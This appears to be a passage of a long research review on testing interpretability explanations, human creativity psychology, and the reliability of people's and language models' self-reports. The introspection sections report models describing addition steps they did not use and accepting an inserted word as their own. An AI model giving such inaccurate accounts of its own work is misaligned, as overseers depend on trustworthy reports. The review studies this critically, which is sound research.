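Another part tests whether methods can locate a variable in an algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The second result is a reason for caution about explanations built from such features, although it doesn't come from a direct test of attribution graphs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components later made substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark. Sutter and colleagues' results make these improvements hard to interpret. The new methods may be finding variables that linear ones miss, or their extra flexibility may account for some of the improvement. Good results on unseen names would favour the first explanation.

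Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit so they could check directly whether methods found it. This is the clearest protection against convincing but false explanations, though it shows only that a method works on a circuit people designed. Of the benchmark's four tasks, only the science questions depend much on stored facts, and none isolates the step of combining two facts.

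### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If an explanation identifies what a model does, it should help predict when the model will go wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B with five tasks and ten kinds of change to the input. In one task, the model had to decide whether an item's price was between two limits. Changing the currency shouldn't matter, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

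In counterfactual simulation, the paper's most successful method, researchers first use familiar questions to locate an important variable in the model, such as the result of a price comparison. They then give the model an unfamiliar question and copy its activity for that variable into its runs on several familiar questions that it had answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm implies, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the researchers predict that its answer to the unfamiliar question is right.

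The table compares this with using the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise right answers. A score is the chance that the method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency in price questions | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
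| Names from another language in the name task | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reworded prompt in an instruction-following task | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was largest on tasks with a simple, well-understood algorithm and much smaller on the exam, which covers many subjects and has no single algorithm. Many creative tasks are probably more like the exam.

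Huang and colleagues found that higher interchange accuracy usually went with better predictions of whether the model's answer would be right, but not when interchange accuracy was close to perfect. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computed this activity easily for right and wrong answers alike. An explanation can therefore pass a test of counterfactual control without helping much to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

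Studdiford and Misra, in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (September 2026), tested mechanisms on words they added to the models after finding those mechanisms. They studied how two small Qwen models that accept both text and images make verbs agree with nouns, as in "the dog is" and "the dogs are". They used four methods to find activity that controlled the choice of verb for real nouns. They then added two invented nouns, one singular and one plural, and trained only the vectors for these words. They trained some versions on sentences that showed whether the nouns were singular or plural, and others on pictures of one creature or several, with captions that were identical except for the noun.

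The models chose the right verb for the new nouns more often than chance, though less reliably than for real ones. To test the mechanisms, Studdiford and Misra measured how far an intervention shifted the model from one verb to the other:

$$\text{effect} = \log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p^*(\text{are})}{p^*(\text{is})}\right)$$

Stars mark the probabilities after the intervention, and 0 means no effect. If the probability of "is" fell from 0.8 to 0.2 while that of "are" rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the effect would be $\log 16$, or about 2.8. The average effect on the new nouns was generally above 0 with all four methods, and it did not differ significantly between nouns learned from text and nouns learned from pictures.

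This result is good evidence that the methods had found something more general than a list of nouns. It is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the rest of the model was frozen and the new words had to work through its existing mechanisms. Agreement is also much easier to predict than a combination of facts or a poem, because it is a simple grammatical rule with two possible outcomes.

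A competition planned for July 2026 applies the idea to much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving entrants an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it. Entrants have to predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle has different side lengths. The organisers can generate as many variants as they need from a symbolic version of each solution. The hidden test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases.

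In the organisers' first trials, a probe on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points. The competition rewards correct predictions, not explanations, so an entry could win by detecting that a model is unsure without identifying how it solves the problem. Still, an account of the model's reasoning would be hard to take seriously if its predictions were no more accurate than the confidence classifier's.

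### When the output is one of a kind

These tests assume that a behaviour recurs. A model may write a particular limerick only once, and an explanation built from it will fit it almost automatically, just as an attribution graph's corrected copy always reproduces the original output. Geiger and colleagues concede that, for explaining a single precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to ask for more than a causal mapping that works. But thousands of explanations might meet that standard.

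Researchers have to specify the explanation before they examine the outputs that will test it, including the components or directions involved, the layers where they will intervene and the strength of each intervention. Otherwise they can adjust these choices until the result seems to support the explanation. The explanation also has to cover a range of related outputs, not just the one that prompted it.

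The explanation is fairly easy to test for the radon question. If the model finds the age at death and then the element with that atomic number, it should do the same for people whose ages at death have probably never appeared in such a question. Its mistakes would be especially informative. If someone died at 85 but the model says 84 when asked for the age directly, the explanation predicts that it will answer the combined question with polonium (element 84) instead of astatine (element 85), a mistake that a memorised correct answer would not produce.

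For limericks, researchers can at least predict which kinds an ablation will make more or less common. If a model's jokes about radiation in limericks about radon come from its knowledge that radon is radioactive, ablating that knowledge should remove those jokes from 100 new samples. Jokes about how rarely radon reacts with other elements should remain. If those disappeared too, the ablation probably damaged something broader, such as the model's knowledge of radon or its ability to joke.

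The outputs that an explanation rules out matter as much as those it allows. Predicting that a couplet will rhyme is a weak test, because almost any account of a competent model would imply it. A stronger test is to predict that the line about the carrot will stop using comparisons when researchers suppress "rabbit", since a run of new lines with comparisons would count against the explanation. Researchers can also calculate in advance which new picture a model will produce, but only for some small image generators.

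## What research on human idea generation can establish

Researchers need a possible explanation of how a model writes a limerick before they can test one. Psychologists have studied for decades how people make new things out of what they remember. Their experiments suggest what to look for inside a model and how to tell a new idea from a remembered one. These experiments are much weaker evidence that models and people arrive at ideas in the same way.

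### New animals with old parts

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to draw animals from a distant planet. As Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) recount in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, the drawings nearly always had symmetrical bodies, sense organs and limbs. These features remained when Ward asked people to go beyond their wildest imagination.

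The task may have encouraged this. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that such experiments use prompts that bring familiar examples to mind, and a creature with no limbs or senses might not seem like an animal. Ward also couldn't know which animals each person had seen or was thinking of.

In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) gave some students a known memory to draw on by showing them three invented creatures for 90 seconds, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. They then removed the pictures and gave all the students 20 minutes to draw new creatures. On average, 37% of the creatures had tails if the student had seen the examples, compared with 15% if not. The examples also raised the share with antennae from 5% to 17%, but barely increased the share with four legs.

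The students might have thought that the researchers wanted imitations. To check, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with different instructions and 20 students in each group:

| What the students saw and heard | Average frequency of the three planted features |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be as different as possible | 33% |
| Examples, with a request to make similar creatures | 44% |

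Asking students to make their creatures different did not reduce the effect, and the rise from 25% to 33% could be chance. Asking for similar creatures increased the effect, so the students in the second row probably hadn't been imitating on purpose.

People can also pick up an idea that no example states. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), the example creatures had fangs, spikes and weapons. Students who saw them used those features more often, and also added horns, claws and armour, which the examples didn't have. The average frequency of these extra features was 12%, compared with 3% for students who saw no examples. In a second experiment, unscrambling sentences about hostility raised this average from 5% to 18% without any pictures. Hardly any of the students who saw the hostile creatures mentioned hostility when the researchers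 later asked what the examples had in common.

The examples probably brought hostility to mind, which in turn suggested horns. Hostility would then be an intermediate concept, like the number 86 in the radon question.

### Remembered ideas that seem new

Unlike Boden's twelve-year-old, an adult who compares sleep to knitting may have read *Macbeth* and forgotten it. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism.

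Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced cryptomnesia in the laboratory in 1989. Group members took turns answering a problem, such as naming examples of a category. Each person later tried to recall only their own answers, and then to give new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that people mistook others' ideas for their own in 3% to 9% of cases.

These figures may include some guesses. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made people recall a fixed number of answers, so some may have filled the gaps with answers they suspected were someone else's. When Hollins and colleagues let people stop whenever they liked, people still listed some of their partner's ideas as their own, but they more often listed their own ideas as their partner's. The errors therefore seem to result from poor memory for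 where ideas came from, not a tendency to take credit.

In a 1997 experiment that Marsh, Ward and Landau summarise, small groups suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to suggest ideas that nobody had mentioned before. About 20% of these "new" ideas had come up the previous week. Yet when the same people saw a list of ideas and had to say where each came from, their plagiarism rate was a few percent at most. They had information in memory that could have prevented most of the errors, but they didn't use it while producing ideas.

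This suggests the hypothesis that a language model can correctly attribute a sentence to Tolkien when asked about it, but still reproduce the sentence as its own when writing a story. If so, the ability to recognise a source would do little to prevent the model from copying it.

### What happens just before a new idea

In the Alternative Uses Test, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick or a car tyre. When researchers had participants think aloud during this task, their early answers tended to be uses they remembered, and their later ones uses they worked out.

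Benedek, Jauk and colleagues (2014), in *To create or to recall?*, looked for this difference in the brain. They had 35 people in a scanner think of uses for 15 objects, spending a minute on each. Afterwards, the participants marked each idea as old, if they had known it before, or new. For most people, using a car tyre as a swing would be an old idea, while using it as a picture frame might be a new one. The average person gave 48 old ideas and 37 new ones. Old ideas dominated at the start, and new ones became more common later. Raters who didn't know which ideas were old or new judged the new ones more creative.

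In the four seconds before people spoke, part of the left parietal cortex was more active for new ideas than for old ones. Other researchers have linked this region to imagining future events. Benedek and colleagues found no difference in areas involved in memory, such as the hippocampus, though they had expected these to be more active before old ideas. They conclude that making a new idea draws on memory about as much as recalling an old one does.

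That is plausible, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. The labels are also uncertain, because someone who has forgotten the source of an idea will mark it as new. Even a reliable difference in activity would show only where the brain treats new and old ideas differently, not which memories a person combined or how. A probe that reads a model's activity without changing it has the same limitation.

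### Three accounts of how people do it

In the 1960s the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative ideas come from remote associations. For most people, "table" leads strongly to "chair". Mednick thought that in creative people the obvious association is less dominant, so more distant ones can come to mind. His Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "apple", "house" and "family", and asks for one that goes with all of them, which in this case is "tree". Smith and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people did worse on the test if they had just studied pairs such as "apple" and "pie". This fits Mednick's account, since a strong association seems to have blocked a useful weaker one.

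Association explains how two ideas come together better than it explains the properties of the combination, which are the focus of research on conceptual combination. Marsh, Bink and Hicks note that people expect a wooden spoon to be large, though neither "wooden" nor "spoon" implies it. People also expect a pet bird to talk, though they don't list talking as a property of pets or of birds. Some of these properties could come from memories of actual spoons and parrots. Others seem to arise when people try to make sense of the combination, as when they describe rugby players who knit as bizarre.

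Ronald Finke, Ward and Steven Smith proposed a broader account in 1992 called "geneplore", from "generate" and "explore". People first produce a rough idea by retrieving, associating or transforming what they know, then explore what it could be used for and revise it. The planted tails and antennae fit the first stage well. But the account allows so many processes in each stage that few results could count against it, so it is more useful as a list of processes to look for than as a theory to test.

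In a later version of this account, *The Predictive Creative Mind*, Valtulina and de Rooij (2019) add prediction. They argue that blindly trying combinations would be too slow, and propose that people choose concepts they expect to be productive and abandon them when the resulting ideas disappoint. Their evidence comes from the reasons 57 students gave for their choices, so it depends on how well people can explain why they chose as they did.

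### What the creativity tests measure

Researchers score the Alternative Uses Test for the number of ideas, their variety, their detail and their originality. The Divergent Association Test, usually called the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. It is the test on which Schapiro and colleagues raised models' scores by changing their weights. A program turns the first seven valid words into vectors and averages the distances between all 21 pairs:

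$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for word $i$. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, so the pair adds little to the score, while "cat" and "theorem" add more. If the average cosine similarity were 0.2, the score would be 80.

Both tests have some validity for people. Benedek and colleagues consider the predictive validity of tests like Alternative Uses reasonable, and *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) cites evidence that the noun test predicts performance on a variety of creative tasks. But neither measures creativity itself. In *The Role of Intuition in the Generation and Evaluation Stages of Creativity*, Pétervári, Osman and Bhattacharya (2016) note severe criticism of using them as creativity measures, since creative work also requires people to select and develop good ideas. *Incubation and Intuition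 in Creative Problem Solving* points out that scoring answers by rarity also does not distinguish a new idea from an unusual memory.

The last problem is worse for models because their training data may include published answers. In 2014, Benedek and colleagues gave a car tyre used as a picture frame as an example of a new idea, and a model that gives this answer today may have learned it from their paper. Other articles contain the test questions, scoring rules and long lists of sample answers. Asking about objects that published tests haven't used would help, but the training data could still include the same use proposed for a similar object.

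Comparisons of people's and models' average scores have given conflicting results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight published studies. People scored higher in some and models in others. In several, the model beat the average person, but the best people matched or beat the model. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

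Domanti and colleagues' own experiment is more useful because it tests whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. Psychologists can build a network of a person's concepts from the words that person tends to list together. More creative people usually have less rigid networks, with shorter paths between concepts and fewer isolated groups. The researchers compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students, split into a more creative and a less creative group. GPT-4o's network was more rigid than either group's. If the human pattern applied to the model, its ideas would have been the least original of the three, but they were more original than those of the less creative students.

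The evidence linking test scores to wider ability also comes from differences between people, and the link may not hold for models. When Schapiro and colleagues steered models, for example, higher noun scores didn't reliably lead to better results on other creative tasks. A high score shows that a model can produce the kind of answer the test rewards, but not whether the model recalled the answer, picked words from unrelated subjects by a simple rule, or searched through associations as Mednick thought people do.

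### Searching memory for animals

When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to name them in clusters, such as several farm animals followed by several sea creatures. According to one theory, people search memory much as animals forage. They name farm animals until more become hard to recall and then switch to another group, just as an animal eats berries from one bush until they become scarce and then looks for another.

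Clusters alone don't show that people decide when to switch between them. *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes research in which a random walk through a network of related words also produced human-like clusters and switches. Such a walk will often stay among farm animals for a while because they are closely connected.

In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) examined the activations of five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They could use the Jacobian lens on four of them. At each point in a list of animals, they counted how many animals from the current category were among the lens's 25 strongest words and not yet on the list. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models, the count predicted switches better than the number of animals left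 in the whole category did. The lens also showed words such as "water" becoming stronger before the model moved to water animals.

The researchers then intervened by adding the direction for a category word, which made Gemma-2-9B name an animal from that category next in up to 45% of attempts. They also found a more general direction that separated switching categories from staying in one. Steering along it raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 7%. Random directions of the same strength had less effect.

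This is good evidence that the model represents something that influences when it changes category. It is less clear that the model searches the same way without steering as it does with it. In the published example of a list with few switches, Gemma named the cow four times, so it stayed in the category partly by repeating itself.

Leckie and colleagues point out several parallels between the models and people. People pause for longer before a switch, and their brain activity builds up as a cluster goes on. In the models, the next animal is less probable before a switch, and activity along the switching direction also builds up. However, a lower probability is not the same as a longer pause, and the researchers leave open whether the similarities are deep or superficial.

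Even the lists of animals that people and models produce differ when researchers measure them in more detail. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared 82 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overall, people moved further in meaning from one animal to the next, varied their steps less predictably and covered a wider range of meanings. The researchers tested each model at eight levels of randomness, and no model matched people on all three measures at any level. GPT-4o's step size matched people's at some levels but not at those in between, so some of the matches may be coincidental.

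They suggest that current model architectures can't reproduce the human balance, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They first instructed the models to play a chef or some other worker, and a different prompt might have changed the lists. Comparing outputs alone also can't prove whether humans and models use the same mechanism.

### Similar answers, different routes

Suppose $M$ is the claim that a model searches its memory as people do, and $O$ is the observation that its lists look human. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the observation on the odds:

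$$\frac{P(M \mid O)}{P(\text{not } M \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid M)}{P(O \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so their lists would probably look fairly human whatever the mechanism. If the chance of human-like lists were 90% with a shared mechanism and 80% without one, seeing such lists would multiply the odds by only 1.125. A result that had a 90% chance if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false would multiply the odds by 9. A successful intervention could be evidence that strong if the rival explanations predict a different result.

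People remember the first and last items in a list best, and *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar effects in a language model. The paper argues that these effects come from statistical patterns in the training text and don't follow automatically from the model's architecture. Clusters of animals in a model's lists could also come from the training text, since people wrote most of the lists that models learn from.

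The designs of the human experiments are easier to borrow than their conclusions. Researchers could plant a feature in a model's prompt or training data, ask for something different, and check whether the feature comes back. Marsh, Ward and Landau's experiment on invented words supplies a good control. One group saw words that followed a different rule for each category. The words for fruit, for example, all had three letters and ended in "d". A second group saw the same words mixed across the categories, so that no rule held. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of a shared pattern from the effect of the words themselves, and the same comparison would work with a model's training set.

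Researchers can also run tests on models that are impossible with people. Nobody has a full record of what a student saw before the experiment, and a student who has drawn one set of creatures can't undo that experience before drawing another. With an open model, researchers can train two copies that differ only in the planted examples and run each as often as they like.

Interpretability researchers could repeat the experiment with fangs, spikes and weapons by asking a model to describe new creatures and checking whether the lens shows "hostile" before the model mentions horns. They could then replace that concept with "friendly". If hostility is the middle step, horns, claws and armour should become rarer while the number of legs stays about the same. Marsh, Bink and Hicks could change what students saw or read beforehand, but they couldn't replace the idea of hostility once a student had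 started to draw.

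## What people's and models' own explanations can establish

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people can solve a problem and be wrong about what led them to the solution, so asking them, though the simplest way to find out, is not always reliable. The students who drew horned creatures after seeing hostile examples hardly ever named hostility when researchers asked what the examples had in common.

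### A hint that solvers did not credit

Maier (1931) hung two cords from the ceiling of a room and asked 61 people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. One solution was to pull a cord in with a pole. The solution that interested Maier was to tie a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other cord.

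If people were still stuck after at least ten minutes, Maier walked past the middle cord and set it moving, as if by accident. Many then found the pendulum solution within about a minute. According to a popular account, *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*, only a third of the participants realised that the moving cord had been a hint. One solver, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord as a hint. This helped nobody, but people who saw it before the useful hint credited it with their solution.

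The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed this and many similar experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible given their general beliefs about causes.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. These reasons may have been partly true, but they left out the influence of the word pairs.

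Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants. The participants could therefore have been using common knowledge instead of remembering their own thinking. Some tests of language models now make the same comparison between the model and an outside observer.

### Reporting thoughts as they occur

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. Someone adding numbers aloud can report the digits they are attending to, because those are in short-term memory. If asked later why they gave an answer, they may have to infer the reason because it was never in short-term memory.

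In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed ($r = -0.03$), although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain or describe their thinking improved their performance, so it must have changed what they were doing. These results support Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask people for their current thoughts. They don't show that the reports are complete, since people can't report an influence they never noticed.

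Sudden ideas may be an exception to the general result. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people stopped talking just before an insight, and in which thinking aloud made insight problems harder to solve. They also cite a finding that pauses were 6.5 seconds longer before ideas that came with an "aha" than before other ideas. People thinking aloud may therefore say the least just when a new idea appears.

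### Whether a feeling of insight signals a good idea

People often trust an idea more when it arrives with an "aha". McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, tested whether they should. They first reanalysed two weeks of diaries from 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who had rated the creativity of their best idea each day and rated the same ideas again six months later. The average ratings, on a seven-point scale, were:

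| Ideas | At the time | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an "aha" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without one | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an "aha" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without one | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' "aha" ideas were rated lower the second time. Part of this drop could be statistical, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when repeated. Both sets of ratings were also the participants' own opinions.

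The second study avoided some of these problems. A hundred people solved puzzles like those in Mednick's Remote Associates Test, where the goal is to find a word that goes with three others ("cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). They also invented uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two independent judges rated the uses for creativity. After each response, participants rated their feeling of insight from 0 to 10.

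On the puzzles, the feeling of insight tracked accuracy fairly well, with an average within-person correlation of 0.59. On the invented uses, its correlation with the judges' ratings was only 0.16. Each extra point of insight went with a rise of 0.27 points in people's ratings of their own ideas but only 0.08 in the judges' ratings, both on five-point scales.

The difference makes sense, because a solver can check "cheese" against all three clues before rating the feeling, while someone who thinks of a new use for a brick has no comparable way to confirm it. Ease can mislead people in a similar way. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* (Puente-Díaz, 2023) describes four studies in which people who found it easier to produce ideas overrated their creativity more.

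### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Models can also give convincing accounts of processes they didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. It was describing the method schools teach, but the attribution graph showed two other calculations running in parallel.

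One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers tested the addition-table feature on a different task, predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, matching the last digit of 18.

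The model correctly said that it used the sum of 6 and 9, but the graph shows no step for carrying the 1. The rough estimate does that job instead. The graph is incomplete, so the model may still have a carrying step, but its explanation also omits the estimate, which the graph does show. Anyone who knew school arithmetic could have given the same explanation without examining the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

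### Reports that depend on internal activity

Other reports depend on what is happening inside the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The Jacobian lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

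As in the tests on two-hop questions, they then split each concept's pattern into a lens part, which here accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They gave both parts the same strength and repeated the swaps across 14 categories. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for single-word lens directions. The remainder's rate fell to zero when they held the relevant lens coordinates fixed.

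This is good evidence that a small part of the activity controls what the model reports. The result is somewhat less surprising than it sounds, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model may produce. Naming a sport is also much easier than explaining how one chose it.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using, as it did with line widths and Spanish text. This may be why a model can add correctly but describe the process wrongly. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only if the researchers asked when the events took place.

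### Noticing an injected thought

A stricter test is to change a model's internal activity and check whether its answers report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told a model that researchers might inject a "thought", then added the direction for a concept to its activity. When the direction was derived from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1's response described something related to loudness or shouting.

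Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up other details, such as the thought being "overly intense".

He sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- It has to be accurate.
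- It has to depend causally on the state it describes.
- The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model must represent the state as its own, beyond simply having an urge to produce the word.

The experiments don't directly establish the last condition. Haiku's account of its addition fails the first.

One experiment shows that a model's report can depend on its internal activity and still be false. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's previous answer, and when asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the direction representing "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The report evidently drew on the earlier activity, but the model still claimed a word it hadn't written, as people sometimes claim other people's ideas.

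The 20% figure may also overstate what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing and instead used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done reasonably well on the original test, often classified these trials as injections. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when the researchers added manipulation through the prompt as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without recognising it as a change to their internal activity.

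A model can also notice a change without identifying it correctly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models could detect an injection but often named a wrong, familiar concept, such as "apple".

### Why introspection tests disagree

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report internal changes in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Since a model that always answers "yes" will catch every change, he compared each altered run with an unaltered one:

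$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

Here $g$ measures how strongly the model's report indicates a change. Perfect detection scores 1, while guessing and always answering "yes" both score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

However, the models did contain information about the changes. Probes detected the changes with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, and a model specially trained to report such changes detected them almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a change, which gave a score of 0.647.

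Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, obtained much better results on a different task. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal activity for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when the change was in the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was six layers later. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. A failure in one set-up therefore doesn't show a general inability.

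A model that correctly reports which sentence was altered may still be unable to examine its own reasoning, because the change leaves an obvious trace that the model could learn to report. Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in a network with random weights, before any training.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced how such a report arises. Three open models had to say which of ten words, if any, had received an injection. Their average accuracy on the injected trials ranged from 44% to 66%, although the researchers had chosen concepts that were relatively easy to locate.

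A group of attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the models reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the models most often reported that word, even though the injection was elsewhere. As with "bread", these reports were causally linked to internal activity but were still wrong.

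A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front: Language Models Do Not Report Injected Pain States* (2026) describes injected states that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where its answer formed. No way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

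### Training a model to explain itself

If the information is present but a model doesn't report it, training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B and to predict the results of patching experiments on it. The researchers used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers.

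When explaining its own features that it had not seen in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features. The gap was much larger for whole activity vectors, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 for predicting when a vector would be active. But Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did at explaining itself. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations rather than a special ability to examine its own.

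*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similarly mixed evidence. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

This kind of training also passes on any mistakes in the reference explanations. Predicting a patching result is a more useful task, because researchers can check the answer by running the experiment.

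### People as judges of explanations

People are also easily satisfied by explanations. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices with working parts than for facts and procedures, which is a reason for caution about diagrams of a model's internal parts.

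Working out what such a diagram means could make it even more convincing. McGuinness and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with the key word scrambled. People who unscrambled the word were more inclined to believe the statement, whether it was true or false, especially if they felt an "aha".

A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods this way in 2020, using models that classified text or tabular data. Only a few combinations of method and task clearly improved people's predictions, and their ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped.

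In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations matched their answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, for example, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The models' answers often didn't match what their explanations implied, and more plausible explanations didn't predict the answers any better. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more accurate.

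Even an explanation that improves predictions can have drawbacks. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people judge apartment prices using a model's estimates. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its estimates better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

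### Checking one model's account

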